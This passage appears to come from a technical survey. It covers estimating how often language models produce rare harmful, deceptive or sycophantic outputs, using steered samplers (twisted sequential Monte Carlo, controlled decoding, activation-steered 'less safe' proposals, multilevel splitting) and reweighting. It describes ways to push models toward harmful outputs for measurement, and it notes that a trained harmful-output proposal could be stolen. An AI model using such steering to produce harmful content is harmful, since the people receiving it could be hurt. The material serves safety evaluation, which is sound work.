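Contrastive twists were the best of the six on reviews. On toxic stories they were about level with DPG, with small differences that were within the margins of error. PPO had the lowest KL(q, σ) on toxic stories but a higher KL(σ, q) than both, which suggests that it covered fewer of the ways a story can be toxic. An evaluator using PPO could therefore miss some kinds of toxic story altogether.

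Infilling was much harder. Even for DPG, KL(σ, q) was 4.90, so a typical target output was about 130 times less likely under the proposal than under the target, compared with about three times for contrastive twists on toxic stories. DPG had an advantage here because exact samples were easy to obtain. The researchers let the base model write 25 tokens, treated the last ten as the given continuation, and used the first 15 as an exact sample of what should precede it. They concluded that DPG may be preferable when exact samples are available and contrastive learning when they are not.

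These experiments show that learned twists can come close to the target for a rare behaviour in a small model. They are weaker evidence for particle resampling, which the comparison of proposals did not use. Short children's stories are also very different from the replies of a safety-trained assistant, where the behaviour may depend on reasoning spread over thousands of tokens. Researchers have since applied the method to other kinds of text, including mathematics in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2025).

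### Learning about a behaviour nobody has seen

Learning the twists requires examples of the target behaviour, and Yang and colleagues point out that getting these examples "can itself be a rare-event problem". If the evaluator relies on the sampler's own outputs and none of them shows the behaviour, every final weight is zero and there is nothing to train the twists on. In Liu, Didier and colleagues' *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no harmful outputs for one category of request.

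A graded score eases the problem, because even a slightly toxic output helps train the twists. Yang and colleagues need no examples because they train their proposal on a separate, differentiable signal that points toward the behaviour. Someone has to design that signal, and it must be informative about outputs that fall short of the behaviour.

Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng responded to the problem in August 2026 with *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*. Their method learns through a series of progressively rarer events instead of aiming for the rarest one immediately. The multilevel idea is older than its use with twists. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe a version known as adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a small probability into a product of larger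 ones:

P(score ≥ L_K) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_K₋₁)

The levels L₁ to L_K rise toward the threshold that defines the behaviour. At each level, splitting discards the particles that score too low, copies the survivors, and randomly changes the copies so that they differ. It sets the next level based on the particles' scores. If each level keeps a tenth of the particles, six levels are enough for a one-in-a-million event. With a thousand particles, about 100 would survive each level, whereas a thousand ordinary rollouts would almost certainly miss the event.

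The easy levels help twist learning because they are common enough to supply positive examples. Twists trained on those examples make the next level more common, and this repeats up to the target behaviour. For example, a sampler can start with mildly toxic stories and progress to severely toxic ones without having to find a severe one by chance.

This depends on a score that rises as the sampler gets closer to the behaviour. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent whose tool calls together delete important data. A judge that answers only yes or no gives every harmless run a score of zero, so there are no intermediate scores to guide the sampler. Even a graded score can mislead. Replies that a judge rates as slightly deceptive might be merely vague, and twists trained on them could lead the sampler away from the confident falsehoods the evaluator wanted to find.

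Some behaviours would be hard to steer toward even with plenty of examples. *LatticeSMC* (2026), a study of samplers that generate sequences in chunks, shows that a twist can improve resampling only to the extent that the partial output determines the final reward. If a model's choice between an honest and a dishonest answer depended entirely on the last few tokens, all particles would have the same value until then, and there would be no reason to copy one rather than another.

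The same analysis shows that a twist could look accurate on a test set of mixed prompts, because it recognises risky prompts, and still be useless for choosing between two partial replies to the same prompt. Resampling compares particles that share a prompt, so anything the twist has learned about the prompt cancels out of the weights. In a test on repetition, *LatticeSMC* found that the partial output accounted for 0.9 of the variation in future reward when data from all prompts were pooled, but for far less among particles with the same prompt.

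### Particles with a common ancestor

Resampling keeps computation on promising particles but reduces their variety. After one round, several particles may be copies of the same partial output, so they can differ only in later tokens. Each further round removes more of the original openings, and eventually every particle may descend from a single one.

This happens even when the weights are equal. Drawing K particles with replacement leaves out about 37% of them each round. With 100 particles, it takes about 200 rounds on average until all of them share one common ancestor. A sampler that resampled after every token would reach that point within a few paragraphs, and sooner if the weights were unequal.

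An evaluator can end up with a hundred harmful replies that all begin the same way because the sampler has lost the alternatives, and may mistake them for strong evidence that the model misbehaves in one particular way. The effective sample size can fail to reveal this problem, because resampling makes the weights equal and so returns the measure to its maximum. Counting the distinct openings that survive is a more direct check.

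Evaluators can reduce the loss by resampling only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. In the toxic-story experiment, this gave results similar to resampling at every token. Evaluators can also run several independent samplers, which preserves different openings, and average their estimates of Z, which remains unbiased. Changing how the sampler draws its copies may help less. *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning*, which applies sequential Monte Carlo to mathematics problems, found that severe collapse strongly predicted failure but that the choice of resampling scheme had a limited effect.

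Collapse can also begin during training. When the positive examples come from the sampler, the first kind of misbehaviour it finds supplies most of them. The twists then favour that kind, and the next batch contains even more of it. Yang and colleagues describe the same danger for their proposals, where trying to make an event common can concentrate probability on a few easily found outputs. An evaluator can guard against this by starting from several different sets of twists and checking whether they lead to the same kinds of misbehaviour.

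### Training a model against its own failures

Developers can use these samples to make a model safer as well as to test it. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it. As training succeeds, bad outputs become rare, so the model gets fewer chances to learn from them.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) presents RePULSe, a method that trains a second language model as a proposal for low-reward outputs, using a modified form of contrastive twist learning. The target distribution is proportional to p(x) × exp(−β × r(x)), where p is the current state of the model in training and r is the reward. At each step, RePULSe raises the model's average reward in the usual way, draws outputs from the proposal, weights them toward the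 target with self-normalised importance weights, and lowers their probability under the model. It does not copy or drop particles.

In a toy experiment, the small model DistilGPT2 wrote at most two tokens after a fixed prompt, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability that it would write a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

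The larger experiments used SmolLM-135M-Instruct with outputs of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with up to 100. Both models were trained on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. Zhao and colleagues counted very low-reward outputs in unsteered samples on new prompts, which is the right test of whether the training worked. RePULSe needs two sets of samples per update, so they gave it half as many updates as the other methods to keep the total number of samples equal. It still achieved a better trade-off between average performance and bad outputs on the Llama model. On SmolLM, the improvement appeared where bad outputs were already less common. RePULSe also seemed to make the models more resistant to an automated attack, though the test used only ten prompts.

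The most relevant comparison for steered sampling is between RePULSe and an otherwise identical method that used the model itself as the proposal. RePULSe did better, which suggests that learning where the bad outputs are was worth the extra computation. But the advantage probably depends on how long training runs. When the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, training took longer to converge, and standard methods with twice as many updates did much better than RePULSe.

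The evidence is also limited to failures that ordinary sampling can measure. The Llama test drew 10,000 outputs per training run, too few to show whether a one-in-a-million failure had become rarer. The same reward model guided the training and counted the bad outputs, so some of the improvement may reflect its blind spots. Zhao and colleagues expect the proposal to have more trouble finding failures in larger, better-trained models, which produce fewer of them at the start. They also warn that a capable proposal would be a model trained to produce harmful outputs, and could do serious damage if someone stole or released it.

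## Changing the next-token probabilities directly

Controlled decoding steers a language model by altering its next-token probabilities before sampling each token. It generates a single output from left to right, whereas particle methods copy and drop partial outputs. Developers mostly use it to make replies more helpful or to keep text in a required format, but evaluators can also use it to look for misbehaviour.

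### Steering with a predicted score

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier to read a partial text and predict whether the finished text would have a chosen property. Their sampler multiplies each token's base probability by the prediction and rescales the results to add up to one:

q(u | h) ∝ p₀(u | h) × V̂(hu)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and V̂ is the learned estimate of a partial output's value. If V̂ were exact, this would be the ideal sampling rule. It has the same form as the twist-induced proposal in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, but FUDGE does not compute a weight for the output.

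Yang and Klein tested it on rhyming couplets. Given the first line of a couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, the sampler had to write a second line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. GPT-2 Medium never succeeded on its own, and with FUDGE it succeeded 44% of the time. The text became less fluent, with the average score from a grammar classifier falling from 0.52 to 0.44. (Shakespeare's own lines passed 45% of the time and scored 0.29 for grammar, so both measures are rough.)

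FUDGE saves computation by considering only the 200 most probable tokens at each step. This does little harm in poetry, but an evaluator who did the same could never sample a misbehaving output that contained a token outside those 200, so the estimated rate of misbehaviour would be too low however many samples they drew.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use graded rewards and add a strength parameter λ:

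q(u | h) ∝ p₀(u | h) × exp(λ × V̂(hu))

Here V̂ predicts the average reward of the finished output. At λ = 0 the sampler is the base model, and a larger λ steers more strongly. Later token-level methods keep this general form and differ mainly in how they define or approximate the score, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

Mudgal and colleagues derive their rule from an objective that treats each token separately, so it does not reproduce the target distribution over whole outputs. The gap can be large for rare behaviours. In the a/b example, the behaviour has probability 0.001 after a and 0.05 after b. If misbehaviour earns a reward of 1 and λ is 10, outputs from the target distribution begin with b 84% of the time, but this rule chooses b only 15% of the time. The average reward after the first token is at most 0.05, which is too small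 to change the probabilities much.

### Choosing between short continuations

The blockwise version samples K continuations of a fixed number of tokens from the base model, keeps the one with the highest predicted score, and repeats. If one block covers the whole output, this is ordinary best-of-K sampling.

Shorter blocks can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. When Mudgal and colleagues used reply length as the reward, blockwise decoding with K = 6 did about as well as best-of-50. On helpfulness and harmlessness, it clearly beat token-by-token steering but did not match best-of-K. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) scored replies by the worst of several rewards and found that four candidates per 16-token block did better than best-of-16.

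However, keeping the best candidate is a poor way to learn how a model fails. Suppose the sampler chooses the first token of the a/b example this way, with a perfect predictor. It picks b whenever b is among the K candidates, which happens 47% of the time for K = 6 and 99.5% for K = 50. The correct share is 85%. K = 18 gives that share, but the evaluator would have to know the correct share already to choose that K.

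The evaluator cannot easily correct for this either. The probability of selecting a block depends on the scores of all the blocks the model could have written, so the block's importance weight is not directly available. The evaluator can instead draw a block with probability proportional to its predicted score and record the average score at each step. The method then becomes a small form of sequential Monte Carlo and can give an unbiased estimate of Z.

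### Prediction errors grow with length

Recent work focuses on what happens when the predictor is slightly wrong. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that small errors can accumulate over a long output. In one example, a model writes text by choosing among three letters with equal probability, and the target is text without the third letter. The predictor is exact except that it overestimates the value of any text that ends in the first letter.

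If the overestimate is 10%, the sampler picks the first letter 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The difference is hard to notice over ten letters, but over 10,000 letters the distributions of steered and target texts hardly overlap, and the importance weights would be too unequal to be useful.

Rohatgi and colleagues give a second example, in which the predictor takes each token into account only one step after the sampler has chosen it. The prediction is then the same for every candidate token, so the sampler behaves exactly like the base model.

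Some of the error comes from training. FUDGE labels every partial text with the outcome of the one finished text it came from. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) argues that the true value is instead an average over all possible continuations. It proposes matching only the combined predictions along a text to that text's reward, and reports better value estimates. Mudgal and colleagues prove that FUDGE's labels lead to the right average if the training texts come from the base model, so the problem is mainly noise, which is severe for a rare behaviour because nearly every label is zero.

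Mudgal and colleagues' own method trains each prediction to match the average prediction one token later, a recursion that true values satisfy. In their length experiment, its predictions were much less noisy than FUDGE's. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors do not accumulate if the predictions satisfy this recursion exactly, even for a slightly different score, but ordinary training does not guarantee an exact match.

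Their remedy, a sampler called VGB, can delete tokens as well as add them. From a partial output h, it adds token u with weight p₀(u | h) × V̂(hu) or removes the last token with weight V̂(h). It can therefore undo an opening that seemed promising but has no good continuations. If the real score replaces the prediction at the last token, the distribution of finished outputs approaches the target distribution as the sampler runs longer, even when the earlier predictions are wrong.

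VGB takes more computation. The bound on its number of steps grows with the square of the output's length and the fourth power of the predictor's worst error, measured as a ratio. A predictor that is wrong by a factor of ten raises the bound 10,000-fold, and errors of that size are plausible for behaviours with a one-in-a-million probability. In an experiment where a small model wrote test cases for Python code, VGB reproduced the correct spread of lengths better than token-by-token steering, but did no better on the mix of data types.

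### Combining two sets of logits

An evaluator without a trained predictor can steer with a second set of next-token probabilities. These can come from the same model with a different system prompt, from a fine-tuned copy, or from another model with the same vocabulary of tokens. The simplest method adds the second set to the first:

log q(u | h) = log p₀(u | h) + β × log p₂(u | h) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, use this form in a method called LogitTilt. The alternative is to amplify the difference between two distributions:

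log q(u | h) = log p₀(u | h) + α × [log p₂(u | h) − log p₁(u | h)] + constant

In *PREADD* (2023), p₂ is the model with an added instruction, and p₁ and p₀ are both the model without it. Setting α to 0 gives the unprompted model, 1 gives the prompted model, and larger values strengthen the instruction's effect further. Common function words have similar probabilities with and without the instruction, so the method leaves their probabilities mostly unchanged. Model diff amplification instead compares versions of a model before and after a stage of training. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) adds several such differences at once, each with its own multiplier, to predict the result of training on a new reward.

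High strengths cause different problems in the two methods. Suppose the next token can be ordinary, relevant to the behaviour, or odd, and that p₁ equals p₀:

| Distribution | Ordinary | Relevant | Odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, p₀ | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Second distribution, p₂ | 20% | 78% | 2% |
| Added, β = 1 | 70% | 30% | under 0.01% |
| Added, β = 5 | 1% | 99% | under 0.01% |
| Amplified, α = 2 | 0.7% | 93% | 6% |
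| Amplified, α = 5 | under 0.01% | 48% | 52% |

Adding favours tokens that are likely under both distributions. As β grows, the sampler chooses from only a few tokens, and its outputs become repetitive. Amplifying favours tokens whose probability rises by the largest ratio, even if they remain unlikely under both distributions. The odd token is 20 times as likely under p₂ as under p₀, so it becomes the most likely choice at high α, even though its probability is no more than 2% under either distribution. Text made of such tokens soon stops making sense.

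Skapars and Manino guard against unnatural text by blocking any token whose base probability is below a chosen floor. Like FUDGE's limit of 200 tokens, this prevents the model from producing some outputs. Mudgal and colleagues instead limit how far the steered distribution may move from the base model. They report results only up to a KL divergence of 10, because models beyond that show significant signs of overfitting to the reward. In a safety test, such overfitting would produce text that satisfies the judge without showing the behaviour.

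Steering harder can also distort the results while the text remains fluent. Yang and Klein note that they could steer harder by multiplying their classifier's logits by a constant, but they choose not to because the outputs would no longer follow the conditional distribution they want. In the a/b example, doubling a perfect predictor's logits would make more than 99% of outputs begin with b, instead of 85%.

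### Why steered texts can misrepresent failures

Token-by-token steering rescales the probabilities at every step. This hides how unlikely the behaviour was at that point, which can give a false picture of how the model fails.

The proposal that steers the a/b model only from the second token on starts with *a* too often. It does so 90% of the time, while 85% of the base model's own misbehaving outputs start with *b*. The steered texts don't show that the base model is about 50 times as likely to misbehave after *b* as after *a*.

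Suppose a stands for openings that decline a request and b for openings that accept it. In most of its failures, the model accepts the request from the start, but someone reading the steered texts would conclude that it usually declines and then misbehaves anyway. A developer who used those texts to train a filter would mostly be preparing it for the less common kind of failure.

The rescaling factors supply the correction. At each step, the factor L(h) is the total base probability of the tokens that the sampler allows, and an output's importance weight is the product of its factors:

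w(x) = L(h₁) × L(h₂) × … × L(h_T)

Here h₁ is the empty output, and each later h has one more token. In the example, the first factor is 1 because the sampler blocks no first tokens, and the second is 0.001 after a and 0.05 after b. These weights restore the b outputs to their correct share of 85%.

If a sampler changes probabilities without blocking tokens, the evaluator can record each chosen token's probability before and after steering and use these to calculate the importance weight.

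The same distortion appears in other uses of language models. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) calls it "warping" and gives the weight that undoes it. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) proves for a related method that reweighting each token separately is exact only at the last token. Earlier tokens need a correction for the tokens that may follow.

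According to *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), applying temperature to each token's probabilities gives a different distribution from applying it to the probabilities of whole texts, and sampling exactly from the whole-text version is intractable. Chatbots use the token-level version, so an evaluator should calculate p₀ from the token probabilities at the deployed temperature.

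The distortion does not always matter. Hamidieh and colleagues compared their token-by-token sampler with the whole-text distribution it approximates, using 96-token replies. Correcting for the difference reduced the effective sample size to 53% of the samples when they combined two rewards, and to 11% when they combined eight at a higher strength. But the correction barely changed the average reward, and it moved the outputs further from those of the trained model they were trying to predict. Their rewards measured features such as vocabulary and sentence length, which build up throughout a text. A rare behaviour that depends on the opening words is more like the a/b example, and an unchanged average reward would not show that the sampler had produced the right mix of failures.

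### Token-by-token constraints compared with sequential Monte Carlo

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction on four tasks: stating a planning agent's goal in a formal language, writing the formula of a drug-like molecule, turning a question into an SQL query, and writing data-science code. A grammar blocked tokens that would break the required format. A further check, such as running the partial code or simulating the plan, was too slow to apply to every possible next token, so the samplers applied it only to text they had already written.

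The table gives average accuracy for every task except molecules, where it gives a drug-likeness score. The weighted methods used ten particles. The data-science task used no grammar because the model already wrote valid Python reliably.

| Method | Goals | Molecules | SQL | Data science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.531 | 0.213 |
| Grammar, token by token | 0.086 | 0.189 | 0.559 | – |
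| Grammar and weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.597 | – |
| Grammar, weights and resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | 0.596 | – |
| Grammar and further check | 0.289 | 0.392 | 0.581 | – |
| Grammar, further check and weights | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.618 | 0.346 |
| Full sequential Monte Carlo | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.620 | 0.407 |

Full sequential Monte Carlo scored nearly five times as high as the token-by-token grammar on goals and three times as high on molecules, with a smaller gain on SQL. Most of this improvement came from the further check and resampling. Adding weights to the grammar alone raised the scores for molecules and SQL by about 0.04 and made no significant difference on goals. Loula and colleagues suggest that the bias may be less severe in these tasks than in ordinary prose.

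An evaluator wants the right mix of outputs rather than the best ones, so task scores are only indirect evidence. Loula and colleagues also estimated how close each method's outputs were to the target distribution, using one representative problem per task and 100 runs of each method. Sampling without weights was significantly further from the target in all four tasks. The test was small, but it measured the error that matters for studying failures.

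Weights cannot correct for every proposal. Loula and colleagues note that the number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the proposal. A divergence of 10 would require roughly e¹⁰, or 22,000, samples. Resampling can reduce this number by correcting the particles as they grow.

### What each sampler needs

An evaluator's choice of sampler often depends on their access to the model. Most of these samplers need the model's logits but not its weights. Activation-steered proposals alter the model's internal state during generation, so they require access to its internals. Blockwise decoding needs only the ability to continue a partial output. In the table, "reweighted" means that the evaluator can calculate importance weights and use them to estimate how often the unsteered model would misbehave.

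| Sampler | Model weights | Logits | Trained value function | Second model | Can its outputs be reweighted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token constraint | No | Yes | No, but needs a rule it can check at each token | No | Yes |
| Value-guided decoding | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if it never blocks tokens that could lead to the behaviour |
| Blockwise best-of-K | No | No | Yes | No | Not directly |
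| Combined logits | Only to fine-tune a copy | Yes | No | Yes, or the same model with another prompt | Yes, if it never blocks tokens that could lead to the behaviour |
| Activation-steered proposal | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| VGB | No | Yes | Yes | No | Not directly, though long runs approach the target distribution |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | No | Yes | Yes, the twist function | No | Yes, and it calculates the weights as it runs |

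## Estimating how often the unsteered model would do the same

Importance weights turn steered samples into an unbiased estimate of how often the base model misbehaves, but an evaluator can usually produce only one estimate. Its accuracy depends on the number of samples and on how well the proposal matches the target distribution. If the match is poor, steering takes more samples to reach the same accuracy than running the base model and counting failures.

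### How many samples reweighting takes

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved a general rule for the number of samples. For a rare behaviour it is roughly:

samples needed ≈ exp(KL(σ, q))

Here σ is the target distribution and q is the proposal. The divergence is the average of log(σ(x) ÷ q(x)) over the target, measured in nats. Each extra nat multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2.7.

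In plain sampling, q is the base model. Each misbehaving output is 1 ÷ Z times as likely under the target as under the base model, so the divergence is log(1 ÷ Z). For a one-in-a-million behaviour, the divergence is 13.8 nats and the rule gives a million samples, as expected. Steering saves samples only if it brings the divergence below that.

This is a demanding standard for long outputs, because the divergence adds up over the tokens:

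| Divergence per token | Samples needed for 50 tokens | Samples needed for 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 2 | 55 |
| 0.02 nats | 3 | 3,000 |
| 0.035 nats | 6 | 1.2 million |
| 0.05 nats | 12 | 485 million |

A divergence of 0.05 nats per token means that the proposal makes each token of a typical misbehaving output about 5% less likely than the target does. Over 400 tokens the divergence adds up to 20 nats, and the evaluator would need almost 500 times as many samples as without steering.

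The rule gives a threshold on a logarithmic scale, so it is a guide to the order of magnitude. Chatterjee and Diaconis also proved that, if log(σ(x) ÷ q(x)) does not vary too much between misbehaving outputs, the expected relative error is small well above the threshold and the estimate is very likely to be far too low well below it.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rule with an exact condition. The estimate converges on the true probability if and only if the number of samples becomes much larger than σ(x) ÷ q(x) for nearly all of the target distribution. The difference matters when a model fails in several ways. Suppose the proposal covers half of the target perfectly, at 0 nats, and the other half very badly, at 20 nats. The average is 10 nats, for which the rule suggests about 22,000 samples. Those samples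 would almost certainly include nothing from the second half, and the estimate would be half the true value.

Beh and colleagues' analysis of a Gaussian example suggests that plain sampling may converge faster when evaluators can draw enough samples for both methods to converge.

An evaluator cannot calculate the divergence directly, since that would require samples from the target. The common substitute is to estimate the standard error from the weights and stop sampling when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this test is unsound. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below that tolerance, however long true convergence takes. In an example with 100 coin tosses, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout a run of a million samples but did not reflect the actual error.

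They propose instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated runs, and treating an average below about 1% as a sign that the sample is big enough. Like the effective sample size, this check can fail. They construct a case where it does, because the proposal hardly ever draws an outcome that has half of the target's probability.

### Drawing from a less safe version of the model

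Angell and colleagues build their proposal from the model under test by altering its internal activations during generation, which makes it misbehave much more often. The strength of the alteration is adjustable. A stronger alteration makes the model produce harmful outputs more often, but its outputs resemble the base model's less. Two further settings bring the proposal back toward the base model.

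One is mixing. At each token, the sampler averages the two models' probabilities:

q(u | h) = (1 − α) × p_unsafe(u | h) + α × p₀(u | h)

This keeps each token's contribution to the importance weight at or below 1 ÷ α, but the contributions multiply, so the protection weakens as the number of mixed tokens grows. With α at 0.5, twenty mixed tokens can still produce a weight of about a million.

The other setting is a switching point, after which the base model writes the rest of the output. The tokens after the switch then add nothing to the importance weight, and the only remaining penalty comes from outputs that turn out harmless. If half of the base model's continuations from that point would misbehave, the penalty is log 2, or 0.7 nats, whether the continuation has 40 tokens or 4,000. Switching therefore suits behaviours that the opening words largely decide, such as answering a harmful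 request. It would help much less with a deception that emerges only at the end of a long output, because the base model would rarely produce the deception after an early switch.

Angell and colleagues choose the settings with the cross-entropy method. They generate outputs under a range of random settings, weight the harmful ones so that they approximate the target, and pick the settings that give those outputs the highest weighted average log-probability. This amounts to minimising KL(σ, q), the same divergence that determines the number of samples. They do this on a tenth of the StrongREJECT requests and use the resulting proposal for all 313. The choice can reflect only the kinds of failure that the initial random settings produced.

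The estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary outputs on the same five models. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It could estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary outputs would contain no failures 95% of the time. For every model, the selected proposal had a lower error than proposals using the other steering strengths tested.

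The method also worked on harmless questions. Angell and colleagues used 20 leading questions to measure sycophancy and 20 to measure hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

Brute force is a poor check at the low end of this range. One harmful output in 10,000 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true probability anywhere from 2.5 to 560 in a million. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which brute force found no harmful output, which would be 26% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. This skews the comparison, because a request with a true probability of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its brute-force estimate is at least ten times too high. The agreement is good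 evidence for probabilities of one in a thousand and above, but weaker evidence for one in ten thousand.

Estimates can't be checked against ordinary sampling when the failure rate is too low. The estimate for one request to Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², and an evaluator would need about 200 billion ordinary rollouts to expect a single failure at that rate. The estimate may be right, but the method would also produce a very low figure if the altered model had missed the ways in which Phi-4 is most likely to fail. Since an insufficient sample usually gives an underestimate, an extremely low figure is weak evidence of safety unless something else supports it.

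The experiments covered single replies from models that do not reason before answering. Angell and colleagues propose extending the method to reasoning models and conversations by multiplying the weights across the reasoning or the turns. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a one-in-a-million behaviour, steering would beat plain sampling only if the average divergence stayed below 0.0014 nats per token. Steering probably cannot meet that limit unless the sampler can switch back to the base model early.

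### Testing estimates down to one in a billion

To test an estimator on much rarer events, Yang and colleagues chose events whose probability they could establish by other means. Their main event is that a particular token appears anywhere in the output. Its probability follows from ordinary rollouts, even if the token never appears in any of them:

P(token v appears) = average over rollouts of Σₜ p₀(v | hₜ)

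The sum runs over the positions in a rollout up to the first appearance of v, and p₀(v | hₜ) is the model's probability for v at each position. Every rollout contributes a small amount, so the average is precise. Its relative standard error was about 1% for the rarest events, which had a probability of around one in a billion.

Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a modified copy of the model to serve as the proposal. In each round, the copy generates a batch of outputs and is then trained to raise a surrogate score, with a penalty for departing from the base model. For the single-token events, the surrogate is the log-probability of the target token, averaged over all positions. A controller strengthens the penalty when the effective sample size falls below a set level. After training, the evaluator draws fresh samples from the copy and applies the usual importance weights.

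The penalty is based on KL(q, p₀), which the evaluator can measure from the copy's outputs. The variance of the weights is harder to measure, although penalizing it would seem more direct. The largest contributions to that variance come from outputs the copy rarely produces, so a batch would miss them, and the measurement would be least reliable when coverage was worst.

Yang and colleagues also changed how they score an estimator. The usual measure, mean squared relative error, penalizes underestimates less than overestimates. An estimate of zero counts as an error of 1, while an estimate 100 times too high counts as 9,801. For a one-in-a-billion event, 1,000 plain rollouts have an expected squared error of about a million, because the rare set of 1,000 that contains the event overestimates its probability a million-fold. A method that always returned zero would score about a million times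 better. In one of their tests, the token with the worst estimates showed the largest improvement on this measure.

One measure of accuracy is the 95th percentile, over repeated runs, of the absolute error in powers of ten. A value of 1 means that 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the true value, but the other 5% can be wrong by any amount. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error.

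The table shows some of the results for GPT-2 Small. It gives the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten, and the saving in computing time once training is included. The first two rows are averages over ten events each.

| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Weighted samples after training | Saving including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, in 10 tokens of output | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750× |
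| One token, in 50 tokens of output | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949× |
| Three tokens in a set order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35× |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11× |
| Three tokens in a set order | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 29,000 | 256 | 0.4× |

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. Their headline figure, a saving of more than 800-fold, applies to single-token events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, and it held at every accuracy level they plotted. The savings for three-token events are much smaller, partly because those events are more common, so plain sampling needs fewer samples to estimate them. Even so, these events needed more weighted samples than the single-token ones. When the three tokens could appear in any order, the proposal had to cover every order.

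Training alone uses 38,400 outputs, so the method saves nothing on events that plain sampling can find easily. On Gemma-2, it needed about 1,400 samples for single-token events in the same probability range, compared with 349 for GPT-2 Small at the same output length. Yang and colleagues also tested the method with a profanity classifier. On Gemma-2, 384 weighted samples matched the accuracy of about 47,000 plain ones, not counting the outputs used for training.

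These are the best-verified estimates of very rare language-model events, and they show that reweighting can work for events with a probability of one in a billion. But the outputs had at most 50 tokens, and the surrogate was almost ideal, since raising a token's probability is a direct way to make it appear. Nobody has a comparable signal for deception. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit on how well the method could estimate the frequency of safety failures than to a forecast.

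### Copying promising openings from the base model

Weighted Ensemble doesn't need a separate proposal distribution, because the base model generates every token and the sampler only selects which partial outputs get more continuations. Physicists devised the method in the 1990s to simulate rare molecular events, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models in October 2026.

The sampler starts with N particles that each have a weight of 1 ÷ N. At regular checkpoints, it groups particles with similar chances of misbehaving, then copies particles in small groups and removes some from large ones until the groups are about the same size. It divides each group's original total weight equally among the particles now in the group. The total weight of the particles that misbehaved by the end is an unbiased estimate of how often the unsteered model would misbehave, however the sampler forms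 the groups.

In the *a*/*b* example, 1,000 particles would split after the first token into about 900 that begin with *a* and 100 that begin with *b*. The sampler turns these into 500 of each, with weights of 0.0018 for *a* and 0.0002 for *b*. On average, 25 of the *b* particles and 0.5 of the *a* particles then misbehave. The expected estimate is therefore 25 × 0.0002 + 0.5 × 0.0018 = 0.0059, which is the true value. The estimate is about as precise as one from 2,100 ordinary rollouts. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo gained no precision in the same example.

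The grouping determines how much the method saves. Liu and colleagues group outputs by the model's internal activations early on, when a judge has little text to assess, and by the judge's score of the partial text later. Neither way of grouping requires training.

They compared the method with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and with Angell and colleagues' estimator on toxic stories from TinyStories, giving each a total of 14,336 samples. For one story opening, they repeated the comparison with 40 random seeds. They estimated the true probability as 1.24 in 100,000 from a reference run of about a million plain samples. The row for plain sampling below is calculated from that probability, and the relative efficiencies of the two proposal-based methods are calculated from their standard deviations.

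| Method | Mean estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation across runs | Runs that returned zero | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 1 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
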